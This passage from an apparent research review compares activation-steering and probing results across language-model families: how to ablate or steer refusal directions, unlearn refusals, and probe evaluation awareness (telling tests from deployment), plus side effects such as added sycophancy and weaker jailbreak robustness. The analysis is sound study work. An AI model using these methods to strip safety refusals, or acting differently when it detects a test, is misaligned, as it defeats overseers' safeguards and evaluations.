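| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% | 0.4 | 53% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 0.8 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 0.8 | 71% | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 0.2 | 77% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
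| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0.4 | 57% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% | 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94% | 0.4 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 0.4 | 94% | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 89% | 0.1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 94% | 0.4 | 92% | 58% | 94% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | not reached | 20% | 5% | 20% | 6% |

The strengths refer to the middle layer, except in Qwen2.5-72B, where steering worked only at 75% depth.

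Testing every model at the same steering strength would rank them wrongly. At 0.4, Gemma-2-9B refuses 94% of harmless requests and Llama-3.1-8B fewer than half, although both reach 100% at their best strength. Llama-3.2-1B would also rank above Llama-3.1-8B at 0.4, even though it doesn't refuse much more than half of the requests at any strength. At 0.1, only Gemma-2-27B would look steerable. Using a high strength for every model doesn't solve the problem. Averaged over the ten models other than Mistral, refusals of harmless requests rose from 66% at 0.4 to 88% at 0.8, then fell to 74% at 1.2 as the models' text began to break down.

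The rates at the strength each model needed can't be used to rank the models either, because the tested strengths are far apart. A model that falls just short of half at 0.4 is next tested at twice that strength, so its rate can end up well above that of a model that only just passed at 0.4.

Using a fixed depth causes even larger errors. At 25% depth, steering can make Llama-3.1-8B refuse everything but has no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. At 75%, the results are almost exactly reversed. Family does seem to matter here, since all three Qwen models respond late and all three Llama models respond less at 75% depth than at 50%. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness steering also peaked earlier in Llama than in Qwen. The difference between the two developers' models is consistent, but nobody has traced it to a particular design choice or training step.

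Mistral probably responds so weakly to steering because it has little refusal behaviour to steer towards. It refused only 9% of harmful requests without steering, which agrees with Messenger's finding that Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 95% of them.

Model families also appear to differ when the refusal direction is removed instead of added. With a single direction removed at every layer, the Llama models still refused 34% to 50% of harmful requests, the Qwen models 5% to 23%, and the two smaller Gemma models none. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each layer, the Llama models' refusals fell to between 0% and 14%. The direction probably changes more from layer to layer in Llama, so a direction taken from a middle layer is a poor match elsewhere. The single-direction result is therefore weak evidence that refusal is less one-dimensional in Llama. Phi-3-mini refused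 more with the separate directions (48%) than with the single one (12%).

### Readability through the output layer

Searching every layer and steering strength in every model takes a lot of computation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a measurement that researchers could use to predict which concepts they can steer, and at which layers. It uses the logit lens, which passes the activation at a middle layer straight to the model's output layer. The prompt "Paris is the capital of" passes the test if "France" already gets the highest score of any word in the vocabulary. A concept's readability at a layer is the share of its prompts that pass.

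The reason to expect a link with steering is the same dot product that Park and colleagues used for the model's last step. If γ(y) is the output vector for word y, and we ignore the remaining layers and the final normalisation, adding a steering vector d with strength a changes the word's score to

(h + a d)·γ(y) = h·γ(y) + a d·γ(y)

The push helps "France" only if d·γ(France) is larger than d·γ for competing words. When applying the output layer to an earlier layer's activations already gives the right answers, activations for different answers presumably differ along the words' output vectors, and so their mean difference lies along those vectors too. The approximation should be most accurate near the end of the model, where little computation remains.

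Billa tested this with pairs of one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, using about 88 prompts per answer. Billa measured the steering effect for each pair as the largest rise in the target word's probability at any layer. Across 23 or 24 pairs, the rank correlation between peak readability and steering effect was 0.86 in Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5B, 0.90 in Qwen-7B and 0.91 in Llama-8B.

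Some of this agreement is trivial, because many pairs were neither readable nor steerable to any useful degree. Among pairs with readability above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.50 in Pythia and 0.52 in Gemma, but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. Billa concludes that the measure works better in larger models. However, the highest correlation, 0.93, comes from Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the five. With only 9 to 14 pairs per model, the differences may be noise.

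Billa's measurements in three models also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. The formula uses how strongly the steering vector points at the target word, but this correlated less well with the steering effect (0.73 to 0.84) than readability did (0.86 to 0.90). Readability may predict steering partly because it reflects whether the model can produce the right answer at all. When Gemma-2-2B answered a prompt wrongly, applying the output layer to earlier layers almost never gave the right word either.

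The measure is only slightly better than a simpler rule for choosing a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the most readable layer other than the last gave the best available effect for nearly all of five sets of factual and word tasks. Always steering at the second-to-last layer gave practically the same effect in three of the sets, 92% of that effect in arithmetic, and 79% in geography.

Readability in Gemma-2-2B predicts steering effects in Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.88, nearly as high as the correlation for Llama's own readability. Which facts are easy to steer therefore depends mostly on the facts themselves, and their order is largely the same in both families. The size of the effect differs, however. Steering between continents changed the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B and by 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B.

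These results may not extend to safety behaviour. The pair "dangerous" and "safe" had a readability of zero in Gemma-2-2B, and steering raised the target's probability by only 0.001. But in Armstrong and colleagues' survey, the chat version of the same model refused every harmless request when steered at its middle layer. Billa found zero readability at that depth for all five main task sets. Steering can evidently work with a direction that the output layer can't yet decode, because later layers can still convert it into words.

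Billa tests refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and reports a correlation of 0.945 across layers. But this test replaces readability with how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, which measures detection. In the factual tasks, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, even where steering had no effect. So the refusal result is encouraging for the Llama model, but it doesn't test the output-layer measure.

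### Model size

The Pythia models are the best available test of size alone, because their developers trained them all on the same text. Of Billa's 23 answer pairs, 5 had readability above 0.1 in the smallest model (160 million parameters) and 9 did in the largest (6.9 billion). Billa also reports that steering was 3.4 times stronger in the largest model than in the smallest, but the whole increase came between 160 million and 410 million parameters. From smallest to largest, the five models' average effects were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037.

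In Armstrong and colleagues' survey, the benefit of model size depended on the concept. They fitted a correctness direction to 50 labelled questions and used it to choose between answers. On TruthfulQA, with four options per question, its accuracy was 66% to 74% in the six models with up to 7 billion parameters and 78% to 85% in the five larger ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy ranged from 34% in Llama-3.2-1B, which was worse than the model's own choice, to 93% in Qwen2.5-72B. The answer-basin hypothesis predicts such a rise, since larger models pick the right answer more often. Size made little difference to detecting whether a film review was positive. The probe was 92% accurate in Llama-3.2-1B and 93% in Qwen2.5-72B, though only 67% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

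The effect of model size on refusal steering differed by family. Larger Qwen models needed stronger steering, as did the two larger Llama models, but the largest Gemma model needed the weakest. Steering worked at shallower depths in larger Gemma models and at deeper ones in larger Qwen models. Fitting a single size trend across families would hide both patterns.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) studied how evaluation awareness varies with model size. The study used 203 pairs of synthetic prompts to fit a mean-difference direction at every layer of 11 models, then tested the directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from evaluations and half from deployment. For each model, the table gives the best AUROC at any layer, the depth of that layer, and the model's accuracy when asked directly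 whether a prompt came from an evaluation or deployment.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
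| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 38% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 43% | 52% |

In Qwen and Gemma models, the best layer moves from late to early as model size increases, except in the smallest Qwen. In both Llamas the best layer is in the middle, but the two models are too close in size to show a trend. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the evaluation context in a more abstract form that is already available in the early layers. If so, making test prompts more complex would do little to hide that they are tests.

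A less interesting explanation is the wording of the test prompts. By Manek's numbering, the best layer in Qwen2.5-14B is the input to the first of its 48 layers, before the model has done any computation on the text, so a token's vector depends only on which token it is. Manek fitted the direction at an answer letter such as A or B, so at this layer the direction can only be a difference between the stored vectors for answer tokens, and it contains no information about evaluation. Manek scored each prompt by averaging over its tokens, so the AUROC of 0.754 must come from the words in the prompts. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the best layer comes after just one layer of processing, so wording is a likely explanation there too.

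The larger models may still have a better representation in later layers. The direction came from one token but the score came from an average over many, and Sadeghi and Becker's AUROCs fell when fitting and scoring used different tokens. Averaging could have hidden a later-layer signal that was clear at the answer letter. Testing an untrained copy of each model, or using test prompts with matched vocabulary, would show how much of the early peak is due to wording. The last-token probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* peaked early in only one of six models.

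Manek's results count against the claim by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open-weights large language models*, that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. Their study had only one or two sizes from most families. Manek tested more sizes per family and found that, as size increases, AUROC falls steadily in Gemma and goes up and down in Qwen. With 400 test prompts, the 95% margin on each AUROC is roughly ±0.05, so the fall from 0.792 to 0.690 in Qwen is larger than sampling error would explain. The accuracy of the models' own answers doesn't rise steadily with size either. Gemma-2-2B is the most accurate of the 11 models, and the largest Gemma is close to guessing.

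### Safety-tuned and uncensored models

Surveys can also show the effect of safety tuning, but only if the models compared differ in little else. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) compared Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, an uncensored version of Llama. The concept was willingness to put a task aside to help someone in distress. Claude and GPT-4 wrote 50 pairs of responses to game scenarios, with instructions to favour either people or efficiency. Cadile fitted a mean-difference direction to 35 of these pairs.

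On the other 15, the best AUROC was 1.00 in Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 in Dolphin. Detecting this distinction evidently doesn't require safety tuning, which agrees with Llorente-Saguer's results for harm in refusal-removed models. In Phi-3, removing 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts left the AUROC at 1.00.

The three probes agreed much less on new text. Cadile applied them to 12 Phi-3 responses that people had rated for empathy. The correlation with the ratings was 0.71 for Phi-3's probe, 0.18 for Dolphin's and −0.06 for Qwen's. Cadile attributes this to the models' activation spaces having different axes. But each probe must have been applied to its own model's activations, because the three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so different axes can't explain the differences in correlation. The probes may have learned different features of the training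 texts, all of which happened to separate the test pairs. The differences could also be due to chance, since with 12 responses the 95% intervals are about 0.23 to 0.91 for Phi-3 and −0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen.

Qwen and Phi-3 stayed coherent whether Cadile steered them toward or away from empathy. Dolphin responded to steering toward empathy in 94% of cases, but produced empty or repetitive replies when steered away from it. Cadile suggests that safety tuning may make models more robust to steering, but says that confirming this requires testing more models.

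The comparison can't separate the effect of safety tuning from that of model family, because the uncensored model is the only Llama. It lacks the obvious control, Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Cadile also describes Phi-3 as having no explicit safety training and takes its coherence as a sign that architecture matters. But Phi-3-mini refused 94% of harmful requests in Armstrong and colleagues' survey, so it had learned to refuse at some stage of training.

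Cadile also steered Dolphin much harder than Qwen or Phi-3, relative to how far apart each model's scores were for empathic and unempathic text. The steering strengths were on the same absolute scale in all three models, with a maximum of 20 in Qwen and Phi-3 and 10 in Dolphin. At layer 12, the average scores for empathic and unempathic text differed by 7.84 in Qwen, 5.20 in Phi-3 and 0.99 in Dolphin. The strongest steering was therefore 2.6 times this difference in Qwen, 3.8 times in Phi-3 and 10 times in Dolphin. Sadeghi and Becker put the typical activation length in Llama-3.1-8B at about 10, so the vector added to Dolphin may have been as long as the activation itself, which would make many models produce incoherent text.

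The strength of the push doesn't explain everything, though. At least 90% of Phi-3's replies were coherent under a push of 7.7 gaps at layer 8, whereas a push of 6 gaps at layer 16 broke Dolphin. Strength also doesn't explain why Dolphin broke down in only one direction. There is probably some real difference between the models, which could come from Llama, the uncensoring or both.

### Gemma's activations

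Gemma models have produced several of the strangest results. Gemma's harm direction rotated by 73 degrees during post-training in Llorente-Saguer's study, and its mean difference was a poor detector in Sadeghi and Becker's. In Armstrong and colleagues' survey, Gemma-2-27B needed the least steering, and removing its refusal direction made every reply repetitive. Billa found that readability dropped at the last layer of several models. A learned correction for mismatched normalisation fixed this in Qwen and Pythia but not in Gemma-2-2B.

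Very large activations are one possible explanation. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, a typical activation was about 4,000 times as long in Gemma-3-12B as in Llama. Size alone should not cause problems, because multiplying every activation by 4,000 doesn't change AUROCs or angles, and each layer normalises its input before using it. Scale does cause problems when researchers set a steering strength or a penalty in absolute units, but they can avoid doing so.

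Variation in activation length from one text to the next is a more serious problem. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first averages 100 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 10. The second is 1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it. With 50 examples per class, the difference between the class averages in the first coordinate will typically be off by about 2 by chance, which is as large as the true difference in the second. The fitted mean difference might therefore be (2, 2). Scores along this direction differ by 4 between the classes but have a standard deviation of 20 within each, which gives an AUROC of only 0.56. Dividing each activation by its length before fitting makes the first coordinate nearly constant, and the classes separate almost perfectly. Using the Fisher direction instead would also separate them.

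This matches part of what researchers have seen in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker used raw activations from Gemma-3-12B, and correcting for scatter removed the problem. Armstrong and colleagues divided each activation by its length before fitting their sentiment probes. Their mean-difference directions were 94% to 96% accurate in the three Gemma-2 models, as good as in any other family. The two studies used different generations of Gemma, different reviews and different layers, so the comparison is only suggestive. A small experiment that fits the direction on both raw and length-normalized activations in one Gemma model would settle the question.

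The same explanation doesn't work well for the 73-degree rotation. A noisy mean difference could easily change direction after refitting, but the one in the tuned Gemma-3-1B still caught 75% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so it can't have been mostly noise. Gemma's odd results may have several causes, and some don't hold across the family. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models needed the same steering strength as Phi-3-mini and produced coherent text.

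A survey that normalises every model's activations in the same way can still put one model at a disadvantage. Armstrong and colleagues found that a refusal direction fitted to normalised activations kept 96% of its effect on average when they added it. But removing a direction fitted to normalised activations left Phi-3-mini still refusing 81% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for a direction fitted to raw activations.

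### Beyond the standard transformer

All the models compared so far are transformers that write one token at a time, using only the tokens before it. Masked diffusion language models also use transformers, but they start with an entirely blank reply and fill it in over several steps, and every token can draw on every other. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions in three of these models: LLaDA-8B-Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA-8B-MixCoT. Removing a single direction sharply reduced refusals in both LLaDA models, much as it does in ordinary chat models.

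The architecture affects which token positions can yield a direction. In an autoregressive model, the template tokens before the user's instruction have the same activations whatever the instruction is, so the mean difference there is exactly zero. In the diffusion models, those tokens can attend to the instruction that follows, and Shnaidman and colleagues found directions there that worked about as well as directions from the tokens after the instruction. This difference is one of the few we can attribute to architecture, because it follows from how attention works.

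The paper also tests LLaDA's direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it had no measurable effect, and concludes that safety representations depend on architecture. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because separately trained models have unrelated activation axes. A direction taken from one model should fail in another unless it is first mapped between their activation spaces, even if the architectures are identical.

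State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size summary that they update at every token. RWKV uses a simplified form of attention that can also be computed with such a summary. Billa measured output-layer readability in Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B and found the same pattern as in transformers: nothing is readable for the first 70% to 80% of the layers, then readability rises sharply. This fits Jiang and colleagues' argument that linear structure comes from next-word prediction rather than a particular architecture. The test is weak, though, because readability near the last layer is almost the same as the model's own accuracy. Billa did not steer either model.

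Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Armstrong and colleagues, Billa, and Manek compared only dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. A mixture-of-experts transformer still has a residual stream, so researchers can fit probes in the usual way. Steering could be less predictable, because adding a steering vector might change which experts the later layers use, and the effect could jump instead of growing smoothly with steering strength.

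Some developers build models specifically to make steering easier. A concept bottleneck model routes its computation through a layer whose units represent concepts that the developers named in advance, so a user can turn a concept up or down without finding a steering direction first. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Steerling-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Steerling detected 51 of the hazards and Qwen detected 65.

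On physician-written cases, the most successful change to Steerling's hazard concepts was to set each one near the top of its range for hazards the model had recognised. The model then recognised 19 of the 85 hazards it had missed, but missed 24 of the 47 it had recognised. Turning the same concepts off did almost as well, correcting 17 missed hazards and losing 25 recognised ones. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, so the hazard concepts gave no useful control. In Qwen, a steering vector at the highest strength corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of the 65 the model had recognised. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5, while a random direction corrected 7.

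Qwen did better, but the experiment doesn't show whether a bottleneck helps or harms steering, because the two models were trained and steered differently. The researchers replaced concept values in Steerling and added a vector in Qwen. They also fitted probes only in Qwen, so we don't know how well Steerling's activations separate the hazards.

Qwen's probe AUROC of 0.982, which Basu and colleagues describe as near-perfect knowledge of the hazards, may partly reflect who wrote the messages. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that could tell only who wrote each message would have an AUROC of 0.83. Basu and colleagues also report a 53-point gap between Qwen's knowledge and its actions, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, and the two measures are on different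 scales. A probe restricted to the physician's cases would give a fairer estimate of how much hazard information Qwen encodes but fails to act on, because those cases share a source.

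## Concept contamination: when a direction carries a second concept

A direction fitted for one concept often carries part of another. A harmfulness probe may also respond to violent topics, and a vector that stops a model from refusing may also make it flatter its users. Most papers call this entanglement. In machine learning, "contamination" usually means that test questions have leaked into the training data and inflated a model's score, but a probe can respond to a second concept even when its training and test texts are completely separate. If harmful texts are mostly violent in both sets, responding to violence will raise the probe's test score.

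### Three sources of contamination

The simplest source is correlated labels in the fitting data. Suppose a text's activation contains the vector a if the text is harmful and the vector b if it is about violence. Violence occurs in 90% of the harmful texts and 20% of the harmless ones. The harmful texts then average a + 0.9b and the harmless ones 0.2b, so the mean difference is

(a + 0.9b) − 0.2b = a + 0.7b

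If a and b are at right angles and both have length 1, this vector has length √(1 + 0.49) = 1.22. Its cosine similarity is 1/1.22 = 0.82 with harmfulness and 0.7/1.22 = 0.57 with violence.

Used as a probe, the direction gives a harmful text without violence a score of 1 and a harmless text about violence a score of 0.7. The harmful text still scores higher, but the gap is 0.3 instead of 1, so a little noise will cause errors. Used as a steering vector, the direction adds 0.7 units of violence for every unit of harmfulness, whatever the text. Correcting for scatter, as the Fisher direction does, would reduce the weight on violence but not to zero, because violence does help predict the label in these data.

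Contamination can also come from overlap inside the model. Even if violence were equally common in both classes, superposition might leave the two concepts' directions overlapping, so that steering along one also moves the other. Better data for fitting the direction can't remove this overlap, because it is in the model's weights.

Two concepts can also affect output in similar ways even if their directions don't overlap. When a model tells a lonely user it is only a chatbot, it is declining something, much as it does when it refuses a harmful request. Removing its ability to decline could change both behaviours.

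Researchers can distinguish the three sources. If a side effect disappears when they balance the labels, it came from the fitting data. If it remains, they can measure the second concept's score at the steered layer immediately after steering. A change there suggests overlap, while a change that appears only in the output suggests a shared effect later in the model. Most of the studies below measure only behaviour, so they can show that steering has side effects but not where those effects come from.

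### Side effects across nine safety perspectives

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026) tested chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on nine "perspectives", using 18 datasets. One is refusal of harmful requests. Two concern bias, either explicit (agreeing with toxic statements) or implicit (relying on stereotypes). Two concern hallucination, either contradicting a supplied text or inventing facts. The other four are reasoning, social behaviours (such as sycophancy), epistemic integrity (avoiding misconceptions and not distorting a user's statement), and normative judgment (moral dilemmas and political views).

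They steered the models towards less refusal, less hallucination or less bias, and then measured everything else. If y is a dataset's score without steering and y_s its score with steering,

effectiveness = average over target datasets of (y_s − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (y_s − y)²)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5. For refusal, improvement means answering more harmful requests, since the aim is to test how easily steering removes safety. Entanglement uses raw changes and squares them, which gives large changes extra weight. A change of 30 points on one of ten datasets gives an entanglement score of 9.5, while a change of 3 points on all ten gives 3.

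The researchers compared five steering methods. For each one, they searched layers between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, by default, rejected any setting that changed predictions on ordinary instructions too much. The last three columns give effectiveness divided by entanglement for removing refusals.

| Method | Direction | Intervention | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Mean difference | Removes it at every layer | none passed | 6.70 | 4.62 |
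| ACE | Mean difference | Resets the component to the negative examples' average | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| CAA | Mean difference from multiple-choice prompts | Adds it after the instruction | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| PCA | Direction in which the examples vary most | Adds it at every token | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| LAT | Direction in which random pairs of examples differ most | Adds it at several layers | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 |

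The two methods that remove or reset a component did far better than the three that add a vector. Steering strength may explain part of this. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 3. By Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, a vector of length 3 is about 30% as long as a typical activation in Llama-3.1-8B, but less than 10% as long in a later Qwen model. When Siu and colleagues dropped the limit on changed predictions, two of the additive methods made Llama comply with more than half of the harmful validation prompts. No additive method got above 4% in Qwen or Gemma, perhaps because the maximum strength was too low for those models.

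The next table shows the average entanglement across the three models, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the share that comes from harmful changes. These figures leave out political views, where neither direction of change counts as harmful.

| Perspective affected | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
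| Normative judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Removing refusals had the largest side effects, but it was also the only kind of steering that consistently worked. Bias steering never achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement. The refusal column averages over all five methods, three of which hardly changed refusal, so it understates the side effects of the other two. If those three had no side effects, the other two must have changed social behaviours by around 20 points.

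Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts. If steering changed the verdict on 20 of them at random, some for better and some for worse, the score would typically move by about 4 points. The entries for hallucination and bias steering are about that size, and none of the five methods uses a random direction as a control. The 12.9-point effect of refusal steering, almost all of it harmful, is too large to explain this way.

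### Side effects that recur and side effects that depend on the model

In all three models, removing refusals made social behaviour worse, especially sycophancy and attempts to befriend the user, while no kind of steering had much effect on reasoning. The worse social behaviour could be a shared effect on output, since many desirable answers on these tests involve turning the user down. Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a hypothesis but say they can't establish a mechanism from their data.

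The effects on bias and morality were much less consistent. Removing refusals made Llama far more willing to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral dilemmas, but barely affected Qwen. So making a model comply with harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it more prejudiced.

Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political views, moving Gemma to the left by up to 28 points and Llama to the right by up to 25. This measure is fragile because, across the default steering runs, Llama gave neither of the two permitted answers to 67% of the political questions, and Gemma to 35%. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two answers, though Llama would often have given neither.

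Contamination depends on the fitting method as well as the model. In Llama, a vector fitted with PCA to reduce invented facts also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while a vector fitted with CAA for the same purpose increased them. A survey that uses only one method therefore can't establish which model has more contamination.

At all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering. The ranking of methods is only partly stable across sizes, though Siu and colleagues conclude that it is stable. For bias steering, DIM's ratio of effectiveness to entanglement rose from −2.75 in the smallest model to 0.54 in the middle one and 6.88 in the largest.

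### When steering looks safe on standard tests

A more practical use of steering is to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The risk is that the model will also stop refusing harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested in three stages whether the steered model kept its general abilities, still handled ordinary harmful requests safely, and did so even when a jailbreak prompt came before the request.

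They fitted each vector to 256 examples. The positive examples were harmless or borderline requests with helpful answers, and the negative examples were borderline requests with refusals. To protect safety, they also included harmful requests with refusals among the positive examples. One of their five methods, partial orthogonalisation, instead fits separate directions for over-refusal and justified refusal, then removes from the over-refusal direction whatever the two share.

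The table shows three of the conditions. "Safe" means the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 did not label the reply harmful. The jailbreak column combines 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests.

| Model | Steering | Borderline requests answered | Harmful requests, safe | Harmful requests with jailbreak, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 84% | 97% | 55% |
| | Mean difference | 92% | 93% | 27% |
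| | Partial orthogonalisation | 93% | 94% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 84% | 88% | 60% |
| | Mean difference | 94% | 86% | 44% |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 68% | 95% | 92% |
| | Mean difference | 100% | 87% | 77% |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 96% | 96% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 63% | 92% | 60% |
| | Mean difference | 81% | 96% | 44% |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 72% | 96% | 50% |

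All five methods made all four models easier to jailbreak, although general knowledge and mathematics scores mostly did not drop. Someone who ran only the first two tests would probably approve most of these vectors.

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation by plotting the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in two dimensions. Jailbroken harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. A vector that increases compliance with harmless requests would therefore also increase compliance with jailbroken harmful ones.

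A simpler explanation is that jailbroken requests are already close to the point where the model complies. The unsteered Llama-3.1-8B handled only 55% of them safely, so even a small push towards compliance should make it comply with many more. Suppose that requests' distances from that point are normally distributed. Lowering safety on ordinary requests from 97% to 93% takes a shift of 0.40 standard deviations, and the same shift would lower safety under jailbreaks from 55% to 39%. The actual figure was 27%, so this closeness could account for a little over half of the loss. By the same calculation, it could account for most of the loss in Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter in Qwen and none in Gemma, where safety on ordinary requests didn't fall. These estimates are rough because the changes on ordinary requests are small and uncertain, but they suggest that the vulnerability has more than one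 cause and that the mix of causes differs between models.

The researchers also say that the vectors with the largest benefits tended to do the most damage. This is true across methods in Llama-3.1-8B, but not across models. With the mean-difference vector, Llama-3.2-3B's answer rate on borderline requests rose 32 points and its safety under jailbreaks fell 15, while Llama-3.1-8B's answer rate rose only 8 points and its safety fell 28.

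The problem extends beyond refusal. In a second experiment, steering made models rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned, but it also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

### Unlearning refusal in one domain

Changing a model's weights can have the same kind of side effect as steering. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) aimed to stop a model from refusing in a single domain, as the developer of a cybersecurity tool might want. The researchers collected the model's own refusals in that domain and trained it to make them less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. They did this for cybersecurity and for physical safety, then measured refusals in seven domains.

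| Domain | Mistral-7B, original | After cybersecurity | After physical safety | Qwen2.5-7B, original | After cybersecurity | After physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Physical safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 100% | 95% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 42% | 42% | 33% |
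| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| Sensitive content | 23% | 24% | 17% | 35% | 25% | 7% |

Unlearning refusals about physical safety affected nearly everything. In Mistral, it reduced cybersecurity refusals almost as much as unlearning them directly did. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a narrower effect. It lowered Mistral's physical safety score by 30 points but Qwen's by only 7, although Mushtaq and colleagues describe the two models' behaviour as similar.

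Part of the spread probably comes from a general drop in refusals. After the physical-safety training, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 52% to 11%. The bias questions ask which of two people committed some offence and give no evidence, so the bias figures count an answer such as "it is unclear" as a refusal. A model trained to refuse less may start naming someone instead. This change in output would not show that the model stores bias and physical danger along the same direction.

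The two models' physical-safety results also come from different training procedures. For Mistral, the researchers trained a small adapter. With an adapter, Qwen began writing its refusals as computer code, so they retrained all its weights instead. This difference alone could explain why toxicity refusals fell in Qwen but not in Mistral.

The researchers then tested whether activations could have predicted the spread. In the original model, they took 200 prompts from a domain and found the direction along which the activations at layer 5 varied most. They used cosine similarity to compare this direction, the concept vector, with the activations for other domains. They report that in Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to the activations for physical-safety prompts, while the physical-safety vector was similar to those for prompts in every other domain. These similarities match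 the side effects of the two interventions.

The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from only two interventions, and a result for Mistral can't explain why the cybersecurity training spread less in Qwen. The concept vector is also an odd choice because it describes how prompts within one domain differ from one another, and those differences could be in length or phrasing. A vector that separated each domain from harmless prompts on the same subject would be a better test.

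### Fifty-five kinds of harm

If different harms share one direction, we would expect spread between domains. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They used singular value decomposition to see how many perpendicular directions they needed to describe all 55 probes. In Llama, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the probes' total squared length in every layer but one. One direction also dominated in Qwen, but its share was smaller.

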